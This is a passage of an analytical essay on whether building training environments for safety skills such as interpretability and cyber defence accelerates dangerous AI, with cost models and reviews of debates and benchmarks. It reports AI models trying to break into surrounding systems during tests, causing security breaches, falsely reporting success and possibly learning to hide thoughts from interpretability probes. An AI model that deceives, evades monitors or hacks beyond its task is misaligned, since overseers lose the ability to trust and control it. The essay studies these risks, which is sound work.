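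If the laboratory has a fixed budget, it would have spent the $2 million on another supplier's tasks, and *b* is smaller still. But some evidence suggests that good tasks are scarcer than money. Barber and Denain's interviewees often said the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while producing more tasks, and one founder said this was what held back revenue. If good tasks are the scarcer resource, another competent supplier adds to the total instead of replacing someone else's work.

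Computing power may be the scarcer resource. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that sells environments, that training uses about $2,400 of computing power per task, which is more than most tasks cost to buy. A laboratory that trains on 1,000 protective tasks would use $2.4 million of computing power that it might otherwise have spent on ordinary tasks. If it does not buy more computing power to compensate, the protective tasks could add less to general capability than the ordinary ones would have, and *b* could be negative.

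An environment's effects can last a long time because laboratories can reuse it. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites, which it can use again for later models without paying again. Laboratories also save the records of models' attempts and use them in other stages of training. Reuse can help a protective skill last, but a developer who later discovers a large spillover can't take the environment back.

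Developers can already automate the creation of programming tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which started with about 450,000 proposed code changes from public repositories. It kept those that came with suitable tests, had a language model write the installation instructions, and ran the tests before and after each change. This produced 21,336 tasks. Buying that many from suppliers at $200 to $2,000 each would cost between $4 million and $43 million, though suppliers' tasks may be better. A developer whose only contribution is more tasks of this kind can't expect a lasting lead. Interpretability has no comparable archive of problems with ready-made tests, so a lead there should last longer.

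### Is the course of technology fixed?

Mechanize's founders deny that people have much influence over which technologies arrive. Their start-up aims to enable full automation of the economy by building simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data, according to a launch statement quoted in Zvi's *You Better Mechanize*. One founder, Tamay Besiroglu, had co-founded Epoch AI, and the other two had worked there. Fortune reported that the head of PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor to the cause of keeping the world safe from powerful AI.

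Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that somebody will build AI agents that replace workers, because these are so much more useful than tools that assist them. In their view, the only real choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it. They cite as evidence that Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and that Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed telephone patents within hours of each other. They also cite the Aztecs and the Spanish, who were long isolated from each other but both developed intensive farming and states with bureaucracies.

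In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects total determinism and argues that differential development is achievable. History also supports this, since what people did with a technology has sometimes depended on more than whether they could build it. China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but printing with it spread much faster in Europe, where a printer needed far fewer characters. Germany closed working nuclear power stations for largely political reasons.

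But a developer deciding whether to build an environment doesn't need to settle how much of history is inevitable. Even if civilisations reach roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, two technologies due a few months apart could easily arrive in the opposite order. Barnett and colleagues also accept that people can hasten automation, so by their own account *b* can be greater than zero.

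Determinism is most plausible where the economic incentive is strong, as it was for aluminium and the telephone. If it holds for commercial AI skills, one more training environment will barely affect their arrival, so *b* is small. Determinism gives much less reason to expect that somebody will soon build a protective tool that few customers want. Someone could therefore accept the argument and still think that unprofitable protective work makes a difference. The argument is also a weak defence of building commercial environments, because a project that changes little also has little benefit.

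### Progress that builds up

A project that brings dangerous AI sooner may also leave less room for rapid progress later, which would recover some of the lost time. Christiano (2023) made this argument in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* about language model agents, which break a task into steps and use a language model for each. Companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models. If they invested only millions in agents, and agents mattered for overall performance, cheap improvements would remain unmade. Christiano called these improvements "dry tinder" because companies would make them all quickly once investment rose. Making some of them early would leave fewer to make at that point.

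Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would later give back half a day, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. As in his defence of RLHF, he thought later time was more valuable for research, and he added that governments would respond to what AI could visibly do. For technical work, he guessed that a day with very powerful AI systems is worth about two days now, so the half day regained would make up for the day lost.

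In the model, let *b* be the initial acceleration, *k* the share of it that comes back, and *m* the value of later time compared with time now. The danger then arrives (1 − *k*)*b* months early, and the net value is

*v*[*a* − (1 − *k*)*b*] − *c*(1 − *km*)*b*.

If *m* is 2, the broad project's net value is −2.5 + 7.5*k*. It breaks even when *k* is 1/3, meaning that a third of the time comes back. At Christiano's best guess of 1/2, the net value is +1.25. His range for *k* therefore includes both clear harm and clear benefit.

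Christiano didn't think this justified accelerating agents for the sake of safety, and he strongly discouraged trying, because capability researchers were already looking for the same improvements. He also thought accelerating AI in general had become harmful on balance by 2023. *k* can't be positive for every kind of progress, since accelerating everything by a day brings powerful AI exactly a day closer. It should be positive where investment is low and can still grow a lot, and negative where investment is already high. He put *k* for computing hardware well below zero.

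Environments may still be on the favourable side. Barber and Denain compare the $1 billion that Anthropic may spend on environments with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on computing power for research and development in 2026. Even allowing for the difference between the companies, this spending has room to grow. But it is already growing fast, so companies may soon make the cheap improvements anyway.

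Critics argue that early progress can instead speed up later progress by building experience, tools and specialised suppliers, in which case *k* is negative. Christiano thought the previous ten years suggested the opposite, but admitted the issue wasn't straightforward. The reuse of environments for later models is some evidence for the critics' view. Another objection is that if the next large advance is dangerous enough to cause a disaster, any later slowdown would come too late to make up for the lost time.

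Christiano, like Forethought, considered agents safer because people could follow their individual steps. Critics also expected companies to train agents end to end in complicated environments instead, which would make them much harder to audit. Much of the industry has since invested heavily in reinforcement learning. Kourabi and Patel attribute 18 months of gains in OpenAI's models to reinforcement learning and other training applied to the same base model. So people who build environments may be able to use the argument about stored-up progress, but not the argument that the resulting agents are safer.

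Christiano mainly defended publishing information about what models can do, including tasks and evaluation frameworks. He made a wild guess that the benefits were five to ten times the harm from acceleration, because the information would help companies take precautions and governments respond, while the people advancing AI already knew most of it. That ratio is probably too favourable for graded tasks today, since developers can also train on them.

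### Making deployment acceptable sooner

A project can hasten danger without making any model more capable if it removes a reason not to release one. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are therefore unlikely to allow deployment until the problem appears solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may allow deployment while it remains unsolved. An AI that helps terrorists build biological weapons is a legible problem. Wei Dai's examples of illegible problems include difficult philosophical questions about what AI systems ought to do.

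He argues that solving legible problems may have little or even negative value, because it brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. He thinks it would be better to make illegible problems legible, which he considers almost as good as solving them. If he is right, *b* can be large even when training changes no capability benchmark scores.

The argument depends on whether the company would have waited for a solution before releasing the model. If it would have waited, solving the problem early only brings deployment forward, because the model would not have been released with the problem unsolved. If it would have released the model anyway, solving the problem prevents harm without changing the release date. Let *p* be the probability that the company would have waited, *d* the number of months it would have waited, *c* the harm from each month of earlier deployment,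 and *R* the value of fixing the problem in a model that would have been released anyway. The work is worthwhile if (1 − *p*)*R* is greater than *pcd*, or equivalently if *p* is below *R*/(*R* + *cd*). If *R* is 6, *c* is 2 and *d* is 3, the threshold is one half.

Several of Wei Dai's readers thought *p* was low. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself MechaHitler. Wei Dai replied that his argument still applies to whichever problems do delay deployment. OpenAI's handling of Astra supports both sides, because the company paused its largest training run but released the model despite its testers' doubts.

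A more persuasive reply is that many important problems are legible but don't slow AI development. One reader's example was Anthropic's specification of how its models should behave. If a good philosopher declined to work on it, the specification would be worse, but dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. The same reader argued that the best time to work on a problem may be once it becomes legible, because researchers can then reproduce it in a model and test solutions.

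Wei Dai also anticipated Christiano's defence of RLHF, that aligning current models may be a necessary step towards addressing a less legible problem, such as supervising much more capable models. He would ask whether some even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

The argument is a reason to build environments that teach models to expose problems rather than ones that remove faults customers already complain about. A model that finds hidden behaviours can give leaders a reason to wait, but it could also give them a reason to go ahead if the laboratory then trains against its findings until the tests look clean.

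### Safety that the market supplies

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, criticizes alignment work more broadly. He thinks the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the power it gives, whether people or machines control that power. Superintelligence might uncover a "recipe for ruin", his term for a cheap, easily made technology that could kill most of humanity. Aligning one company's model doesn't prevent this, because militaries, open-source groups and criminals can build or modify others. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of additional training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

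Companies pay for alignment because customers, governments and the media want well-behaved products, so Nielsen calls it market-supplied safety. He thinks it makes the commercial development of superintelligence easier, and that nobody pays enough for safety the market doesn't reward, such as preventing the spread of dangerous technologies. His main example is RLHF, which made ChatGPT acceptable to the public and so, he believes, helped start the race that followed. He says many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he very much hopes he is wrong.

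Nielsen regards alignment as a subsidiary goal and compares it to arm strength for a swimmer who wants to reach the Olympics. The swimmer needs some arm strength, but training for nothing else eventually makes them worse. The comparison doesn't show whether the field has reached that point. A world with good laws and strong defences would still be in danger if its most powerful AI systems didn't do what people intended.

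He thinks the best reply is that people have always dealt with new technologies by solving problems as they appeared, and will have AI to help. He expects this to work well in the short term, but fears that superintelligence will advance faster than institutions can adapt. Projects such as Forethought's try to address this by applying AI to defence and coordination early.

Nielsen's idea of market-supplied safety also weakens his criticism of individual researchers. If companies would have paid somebody else to do the same alignment work, an additional researcher adds little safety or acceleration. That would make much of the work wasteful rather than dangerous. To show that particular people increased the risk, Nielsen would have to show that they were hard to replace. Christiano and Habryka disagreed on this point about RLHF.

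Nielsen suggests asking whether a piece of work makes AI companies more central and powerful, or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially in governance and defence. By that test, software-patching tasks count in a project's favour if they help hospitals and utilities protect themselves, but against it if the project sells them only to one leading laboratory, even if they teach a model the same skill in both cases.

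## Designing training environments for safety-relevant skills, and choosing who gets them

A developer decides which tasks go into an environment, how the grader scores them and who may use the result, but has little control over what others would have built. These decisions affect how much the protective skill improves and how much general capability improves along with it.

### From a finished project to a graded task

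In BlueDot's procedure, the builder uses a reproduced project or researchers' logs to find where AI tools fall short, then splits the work into steps, chooses the most important step, defines a measurable success criterion for it and writes a grader. In BlueDot's vaccine example, the model receives a new pathogen's genome and has to find the ten most relevant earlier papers on similar pathogens. A rubric scores the list for relevance and completeness.

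BlueDot also mentions a model that, when trying to repeat an analysis of a small language model, gets stuck on the role of the attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. The rest of this example is invented to illustrate the remaining steps.

Suppose the finished project looked for induction heads, the ones that copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, in a network with 16 heads. The researcher did five things:

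1. Loaded the network in TransformerLens, which lets people record and change what happens inside it.
2. Fed it a string of random words twice over, so that only the repetition could help it predict the next word.
3. Recorded which earlier words each head drew on.
4. Switched off each suspected head and measured how much worse the network became at predicting the second copy.
5. Wrote up which heads do the copying and how strong the evidence is.

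A model that tries to reproduce this completes the first three steps but skips the fourth, and names every head with a suspicious pattern, including some that make no difference to the output. The bottleneck is therefore testing whether a head affects the output, and the task should focus on that.

The builder gives the model another small network and asks which attention heads do the copying and how much the prediction error rises without each one. The builder has already switched off each head in turn and kept the results as a hidden answer key. Each task uses a newly trained network, so memorised answers don't help. A few networks come from early in training, before induction heads have formed, and the right answer for these is "none". These networks should be rare, because otherwise always answering "none" would be a good strategy.

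| What the grader checks | How it scores | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the right heads | F1 score against the answer key | 50 |
| Measuring each head's effect | Equal shares for each right head, if the figure is within 20% of the builder's | 30 |
| Explaining the evidence | Another model answers four yes-or-no questions about the report | 20 |
| Claiming an experiment that is missing from the log | Cuts the whole score to zero | |

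The F1 score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of named heads that are right and *R* is the share of right heads that the model named. Suppose there are three induction heads and the model names all three plus a wrong one. Then *P* is 0.75, *R* is 1 and F1 is 0.86, which earns 43 of the 50 points for naming. If the model also measures two of the three effects correctly and three of the four questions are answered "yes", the total is 78. A model that names all 16 heads gets only 16 of the 50 naming points.

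BlueDot notes that many modern evaluations use a second model as judge. This rubric limits the judge to 20 points because a model can learn to write text the judge scores highly, but persuasive wording can't make a wrong answer match the answer key.

BlueDot advises builders who are unsure about difficulty to make tasks too hard, so that they stay informative as models improve. This works for a test but can ruin a training set, because a model learns nothing from tasks it always fails. Builders should therefore run a current model on every task before training and move any it never scores on into the test.

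### Is it really a Python exercise?

TransformerLens is a Python library, so a model working on tasks that use it also writes ordinary code. BlueDot is right to distinguish the two skills, but a task that uses the library can still mostly train general coding.

A builder can find out which skill an interpretability environment mainly teaches by doing part of the task for the model. In one version, the model receives working functions for recording and switching off attention heads and has to decide which experiments to run. In another, it receives a list of experiments and has to write the code. Suppose the model scores 30 on the full task, 35 with the functions and 80 with the list. It could already write the code but didn't know which experiments to run. If it instead scored 80 with the functions and 35 with the list, the environment would mainly teach programming. The builder could then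 supply the functions in every task, so that most of the reward depends on choosing experiments.

The skills that spill over least into general capability may also be the least worth training. Fluency with one library has little spillover, but a model can learn much of it from the documentation, and another library may replace it next year. Checking whether a component causes an effect is a more durable skill, but engineers trying to make a network more accurate need it just as much as safety researchers do.

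### Choices that change the spillover

The hardest choice is how broad to make the environment. A thousand versions of the head-finding task might teach a model to find induction heads and nothing else. Training it to reproduce whole research papers would be more useful to safety researchers, but would also teach planning, debugging and persistence, which help with almost any long task. As a compromise, the builder could vary only what the skill should generalise across, using many kinds of network and hidden mechanism while keeping every task short and light on code.

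The builder also chooses between training skill and training behaviour. In the rubric above, the penalty for invented experiments trains behaviour and everything else trains skill. A builder could design a whole environment around that penalty by mixing tasks the model can already do with impossible ones, and rewarding honest reports of failure as much as honest reports of success. The model would learn few new ways to succeed, so its general capability should hardly change.

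The environment can serve as a test or as training data, depending on who has access to the program that generates new networks and their answer keys. If the builder keeps the program private and runs the test on request, developers learn how good their models are but have little to train on. Publishing the program gives developers an unlimited supply of tasks. Someone who wants models to acquire the skill sooner has to release training tasks, but can leave out some kinds of mechanism and use those to test models that haven't trained on them.

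The last choice is who gets the tasks. BlueDot recommends publishing evaluations where companies will find them, making them easy to run and helping companies interpret the results. It also thinks a small team could sell tasks to companies. The team would pitch a proof of concept, and a company would pay for about 100 problems, check their quality and order more. BlueDot thinks two people working full-time could finish the first batch in a month. At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 per task, that batch would bring in $20,000 to $200,000.

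Publishing an environment openly makes it available to university groups, but also to every developer who wants better models. Selling it to one laboratory limits copying, but an exclusive contract may keep the skill from the safety researchers the environment was built for. The seller could ask the laboratory to give outside researchers access to the trained model and to share its general benchmark scores with and without the new tasks, since only the laboratory can run that comparison at full scale, but a supplier with one customer may get neither. A promise to use the tasks "only for safety" would have very little effect, because the laboratory trains one model on everything it buys.

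### Better-behaved models or generic training data?

In November 2025, one of the people behind MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field should give more status to people who start organisations. A commenter objected that encouraging young people to do this would by default produce "vaguely safety-adjacent" training environments for sale to the big laboratories. The commenter guessed that these would make things worse, and was fairly confident that they wouldn't make things much better.

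Another commenter thought that working on such environments was net positive but, for people who know the field well, a worse use of time than most technical safety work. This commenter saw a greater than 50% chance that ordinary safety methods, carried out well, will produce AI systems more competent than people and aligned enough to help align their successors. Those methods include training models to lie less and take fewer unrequested actions, partly so that overseers can tell deception from carelessness.

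Reducing careless false reports could make deception much easier for an overseer to find. Suppose models falsely report success on 505 of 10,000 tasks, 500 times through carelessness and 5 times to deceive. Only about 1% of the false reports are then deceptive. If training reduces the careless reports to 20, the overseer has only 25 false reports to read, and 20% of them are deceptive. But if the training also teaches deceptive models to write more convincing reports, the overseer may see none of the 5. The commenter only suspected that some of these environments would reduce real misalignment, and was also unsure whether more honest models would help safety research more than capability research.

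The critic called building environments high-variance. Environments for training models to monitor other models might be worthwhile, but the critic expected most environments to make AI "more helpful" and to serve as generic training data. The example was an environment for navigating Wikipedia. Its makers would call it safety work because it reduces hallucinations (confident false statements), but the critic considered it plainly capabilities work.

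The two commenters disagreed less than it seems, because one described what a good environment could do and the other predicted what people would build. Even the Wikipedia environment could train honesty as well as search, if some questions had no answer in Wikipedia and the grader rewarded the model for saying so. But customers can see a higher rate of correct answers immediately, so the critic's prediction about what will sell is probably right.

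The post's author knew of only two companies from the safety community that sold training data, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations promoting safety. The critic answered that training environments had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within a year or two.

### Lost warning signs

The commenter who defended these environments thought their main drawback was instead that they could make AI companies look more competent and less reckless than they are, and prevent some "warning shots", incidents that alert people to a danger before it becomes a disaster.

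The commenter replied that companies will build the environments that most improve their image anyway, so outsiders' environments won't improve it much further. The commenter also argued that after an incident that better training would have prevented, a company can convincingly promise to use that training next time, so an incident that happens despite good training is more informative. Finally, the commenter noted that researchers can train a model without the environments and show people the frightening results.

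The last reply is weaker for the most capable models, because only their developers can retrain them. Real incidents also get attention that experiments may not. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that in summer 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. It reports that during this time, Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, a start-up that studies the internals of models. Having fewer breaches would have been better in itself, but it might also have made OpenAI less interested in outside help.

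### How customers change a safety company

Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for dangerous behaviour, announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. *The case for AGI safety products*, by its founder Marius Hobbhahn, argues more broadly for such companies on the grounds that some products can both make very capable AI safer and earn a profit, most obviously monitors for AI agents. Customers who worry about leaked data pay for the monitor, and what the company learns from them carries over to rarer and more serious failures.

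Hobbhahn says the whole case depends on this carry-over. If what customers want is too far from what reduces extreme risks, he thinks starting such a company is actively harmful, because its new incentives lead to it "getting pulled sideways", away from useful work. In one of his examples, an organisation sells safety evaluations to laboratories, then makes more capability evaluations and training environments because the laboratories also ask for these and they are more profitable. In another, a company builds safety monitors that customers can also use to analyse capabilities, and shifts its effort to capability analysis.

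People in such a company can trade safety for profit while still caring about safety. Hobbhahn is personally worried about motivated reasoning, since almost every such trade comes with an argument that it will help safety in the long run. One such argument is that selling capability environments might help the company grow and so increase its safety budget. He accepts that this can be true, but finds it hard to tell when it is.

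The growth argument at least allows some arithmetic. Suppose a company sells $2 million worth of capability environments, keeps 20% as profit and spends all the profit on safety. The sale is justified only if the $400,000 of safety work does more good than the $2 million of capability work does harm. The argument doesn't apply to a company that hasn't set aside the $400,000 for safety.

One reader replied to Hobbhahn that successful start-ups usually change direction at least once, so founders should first build whatever sells, then return a year later with more money and a larger team to build the safety product. This may be good business advice, but Hobbhahn warns about this reasoning, and the reader didn't explain what would make the founders return.

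Hobbhahn thinks people who care about the mission should run these companies, because founders interested only in profit would react to risks too late and understand them less well. Apollo has also set up a separate product team and introduced governance mechanisms to keep it to its mission. He suggests that funders pay for six months of exploration before founders choose a legal form. The money would become equity if they start a company and a donation if they start a non-profit. Founders could then find out whether their idea has a safe business model before they owe investors a return. Hobbhahn has an obvious interest in the argument, and he says nobody has yet verified in practice that monitoring works as such a product.

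### Goodfire and the leading laboratories

Goodfire has faced this criticism over a training technique. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire co-founder Tom McGrath proposes using interpretability during training to control what a model learns from each example. A model trained on arithmetic written in pirate language gets better at arithmetic but also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire wants to separate these changes inside the network and keep only the arithmetic. Another of its methods uses a probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity, to penalise hallucinations during reinforcement learning.

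Many safety researchers want to reserve interpretability for testing finished models. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* states their objection that optimising against an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. If training penalises a model whenever a probe detects bad thoughts, the model may learn to have the same thoughts in a form the probe misses. The post grants that selecting among the changes a model is about to make is structurally different from penalising what a probe detects, but leaves open whether the difference is enough to avoid this problem.

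Goodfire runs its hallucination probe on a frozen copy of the model. It reports that this setup kept working through reinforcement learning on billions of tokens (the pieces of words that models process), and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. For other uses, McGrath suggests low-compute interpretability tools for training and slower, more thorough ones for testing. He concedes that the two sets of tools may share assumptions, which would make the test less independent.

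*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, by a Google DeepMind researcher, defends this research by arguing that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and that nobody yet knows which tools this method damages or how badly. The researcher worried more about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, which would probably produce a model that no probe can read. A commenter replied that laboratories tend to adopt a useful technique unless someone has already shown that it makes models hide things. If so, research that mostly shows how to make the technique work could do harm before research on its side effects catches up.

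The technique also advances general capabilities, which Goodfire presents as an advantage. McGrath expects models to learn from fewer examples and developers to get dramatically more from additional computing power. By the standard Forethought applied to learning algorithms, the technique is too general to favour safety.

Much of the argument was about who Goodfire's customers would be. In an online discussion of the essay, McGrath said Goodfire was not working on self-improving superintelligence. A critic asked how that was consistent with serving the leading laboratories, which openly aim to build it. McGrath thought those laboratories were highly unlikely to be among Goodfire's main customers. He argued that because there are so few of them and each would want exclusive rights, a deal would have to be enormous, and a laboratory facing that price would have a strong reason to develop the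 method itself.

He still wouldn't promise to refuse them. Goodfire might want to sell them tools for monitoring models in use, which he considered almost certainly harmless. It might also have techniques that help alignment and add only a small, bounded amount of capability. And if it found a training method that met its safety standards, the method would be worthless unless the companies building the most powerful models used it. This last reason is a good one, and it relies on the access premise again. But it leaves Goodfire to decide when its own standards are met, and Goodfire could earn money by deciding that they are.

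Critics doubted that Goodfire's incentives would allow restraint. In February 2026, the company raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion to "design models with interpretability". One critic could see no source for the profit investors expected other than training the leading models, and predicted that Goodfire would partner with a laboratory and then sell itself to one. The same critic distrusted Goodfire because it had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret. McGrath called this fair and said the agreements were no longer part of Goodfire's default paperwork. The DeepMind researcher sided with McGrath on the business question, guessing that a laboratory would work out such a method for itself rather than pay more than about $25 million for it.

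That guess was far below what a laboratory might offer for the whole company. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report from November 2026, an OpenAI executive had proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The two companies reached no agreement because Goodfire's managers thought it might be worth more in the long run as an independent company selling to several AI developers. The critic has so far been wrong about the sale, but was right that leading laboratories would become important to the business.

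The work Goodfire did agree to is closer to what McGrath called harmless. Its researchers will watch training runs for unexpected behaviour from inside OpenAI, alongside assessors from Apollo Research and two other organisations. But the findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the model. If OpenAI keeps adjusting its training until Goodfire finds nothing with its tools, it will have indirectly trained against those tools.

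### Signs that a project has drifted

People outside a project can't observe motives, but they can observe some of what follows from commercial pressure:

- The builders have stopped asking safety researchers what holds them up, and customers now choose the tasks.
- A supplier of ordinary programming tasks could sell the newest tasks without changing them.
- Sales material quotes general benchmarks and no longer mentions the protective skill.
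- The word "safety" has come to cover accuracy, reliability and everything else that customers like.
- Tasks once reserved for testing have gone into training because a buyer wanted more.
- The researchers whom the project was meant to help can't use the trained model, because one company has exclusive rights.
- Capability sales are growing, but the safety work they were supposed to pay for has no budget or start date.
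- Nobody can name an order that the company turned down.

Some of these have innocent explanations. A company might have turned down no orders because it has had only two, or might sell general tasks for a few months to avoid closing. Founders will find such explanations more easily than anyone else. They should therefore write down their limits before the first sale and have someone who owns no shares in the company check its orders against those limits every year.

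## Judging a claim about cyber defence

Cybersecurity is the clearest example of a field where a developer claims to train a model for protective work. The claim is hard to judge because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills.

### What Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 to do

In October 2025, Anthropic announced that a small research team had worked to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 more useful to people who defend computer systems. According to *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), the team concentrated on finding vulnerabilities (security flaws) in code, patching them, and testing simulated security systems for weaknesses. It deliberately avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation (using flaws to make a system do something its owner hasn't allowed) or writing malware.

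Anthropic reported large gains on two outside benchmarks. Cybench consists of challenges from hacking competitions. With ten attempts at each, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5%, while Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, solved 35.9%. In CyberGym, a model gets a description of a known flaw in real open-source software and has to reproduce the flaw. Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of the flaws on a budget of $2 each, and 66.7% with 30 attempts, which cost about $45 per flaw. It also found previously unknown flaws in 5% of the projects on a single attempt, compared with about 2% for Sonnet 4.

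Patching went less well. Anthropic had Sonnet 4.5 write patches for the CyberGym flaws, then had Claude compare them with human-written patches. Claude judged 15% to be equivalent. The real success rate may be higher, because a flaw can have several valid fixes.

CyberScoop quotes Anthropic as saying that it focused on skills "which we think will benefit defenders". But attackers also look for flaws and probe networks, so only patching mainly serves defence. Anthropic gave no earlier model's patching score for comparison, and it reported no results for a copy of Sonnet 4.5 without the extra work. Anthropic says Claude's earlier hacking skills were by-products of general training, so Sonnet 4.5 would probably have improved somewhat without that work.

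Usefulness is the best supported of the four premises. HackerOne, a company that handles reports of security flaws, told Anthropic that Sonnet 4.5 had reduced its AI agents' processing time per report by 44%. The benchmark results don't show how much sooner the training produced these skills, or how much it improved the skills Anthropic had tried to leave out.

### Hacking skill that came with general ability

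Six months later, Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was extremely good at exploiting software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one test in which the model tried to exploit flaws that Mozilla had already patched in its Firefox browser. It produced 181 working exploits, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. The test left out some of the protections that a real Firefox user has.

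Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train" the model to exploit flaws. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also make the model better at patching. If they are right, leaving exploitation out of the 2025 training delayed the skill by a few months at most, and the defensive training can't have sped it up much either, since general training would soon have produced it anyway. But "explicitly" leaves some room for doubt, because practice at finding and patching flaws could also have made the model better at exploiting them.

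Defensive skills did arrive before offensive ones, but only briefly. In March 2026, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This advantage lasted about a month inside Anthropic, and longer outside it because the company withheld Mythos Preview from general release.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off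 alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the benchmarks measure exploitation, and only one is explicitly about defence. The index is therefore good evidence that models became better at attacking, but it can't show whether their ability to defend improved more or less than their ability to attack.

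OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) places it at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first model OpenAI has put there. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

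OpenAI also reports progress on a safety property. It gave both models very hard or impossible hacking tasks, along with tempting opportunities to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI ran the tests itself, soon after its agents had done something similar to the company Hugging Face. If the result holds up, it is better evidence of differential progress than any of the skill benchmarks, because greater hacking ability doesn't normally make a model more restrained.

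Specialised training can still add to what general training supplies. ITPro reports that OpenAI has adjusted models to find flaws and write patches for browsers, network equipment and operating systems. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), OpenAI claims that the model beats Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse them. The reported gains cover both finding and patching flaws, so GPT-6 Cyber is evidence that specialised training works, but not that it favours defenders.

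### Why a fix favours defenders more than a finding does

Anyone who learns of a newly found software flaw can use it, whether to fix the software or to attack it. Attackers have less to do, because one flaw in one unpatched system may be enough, while defenders have to confirm the flaw, write a patch, check that it breaks nothing, release it and get everyone to install it.

Attackers gain very little from most of these later steps. For example, a test showing that a patch doesn't slow down a web server doesn't help anyone break into one. Publishing a patch is an exception, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn publicly known flaws into working exploits without human help, which used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Publishing a patch therefore increases the danger for a while to people who don't install it, though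 it protects those who do.

This asymmetry lies in how people use the results and may not extend to the skills themselves. A model needs a detailed understanding of a program to fix it properly, and that understanding also helps with attacks. Exploitation also has defensive uses. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms partly because it could write exploits, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Exploits can also show whether a patch works. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes one new OpenAI tool that checks that a patch blocks the exploit, and another that investigates flaws and prepares patches for engineers to review.

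### Which tasks to train on

Developers are likely to build too many tasks about finding flaws, because these are easy to grade. Many serious flaws let a program read or write memory it shouldn't, and existing software detects this automatically. All 112 such findings from Opus 4.6 that Anthropic sent to Mozilla were genuine.

A patch is harder to grade. The grader can run the input that used to trigger the flaw and see whether the program still fails, but a model could pass that check by disabling the feature, such as by stopping a video player from playing any video. The grader therefore also needs hidden tests of what the program should still do, and variations on the triggering input in case the patch blocks only the original input. Maintainers (the people who look after a piece of open-source software) may still reject a patch that passes these tests if it is hard to read.

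Mistakes of this kind are fairly common. The security company Trail of Bits works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, a programme to repair open-source software. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports that the company found 21 regressions (things that had stopped working properly) in more than 130 changes that projects had already accepted. Sixteen affected what the software does, and none broke a security protection. Human engineers as well as AI had handled these changes, so a model working alone might do worse. The regressions would also make good training tasks, because each is a known mistake that earlier checks missed.

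Other useful tasks include telling real reports from false ones, spotting duplicates, judging severity and writing rules that detect attacks. A builder who wants to avoid teaching exploitation can include the input that triggers the bug in each patching task, so that the model learns to test a fix without first working out an attack.

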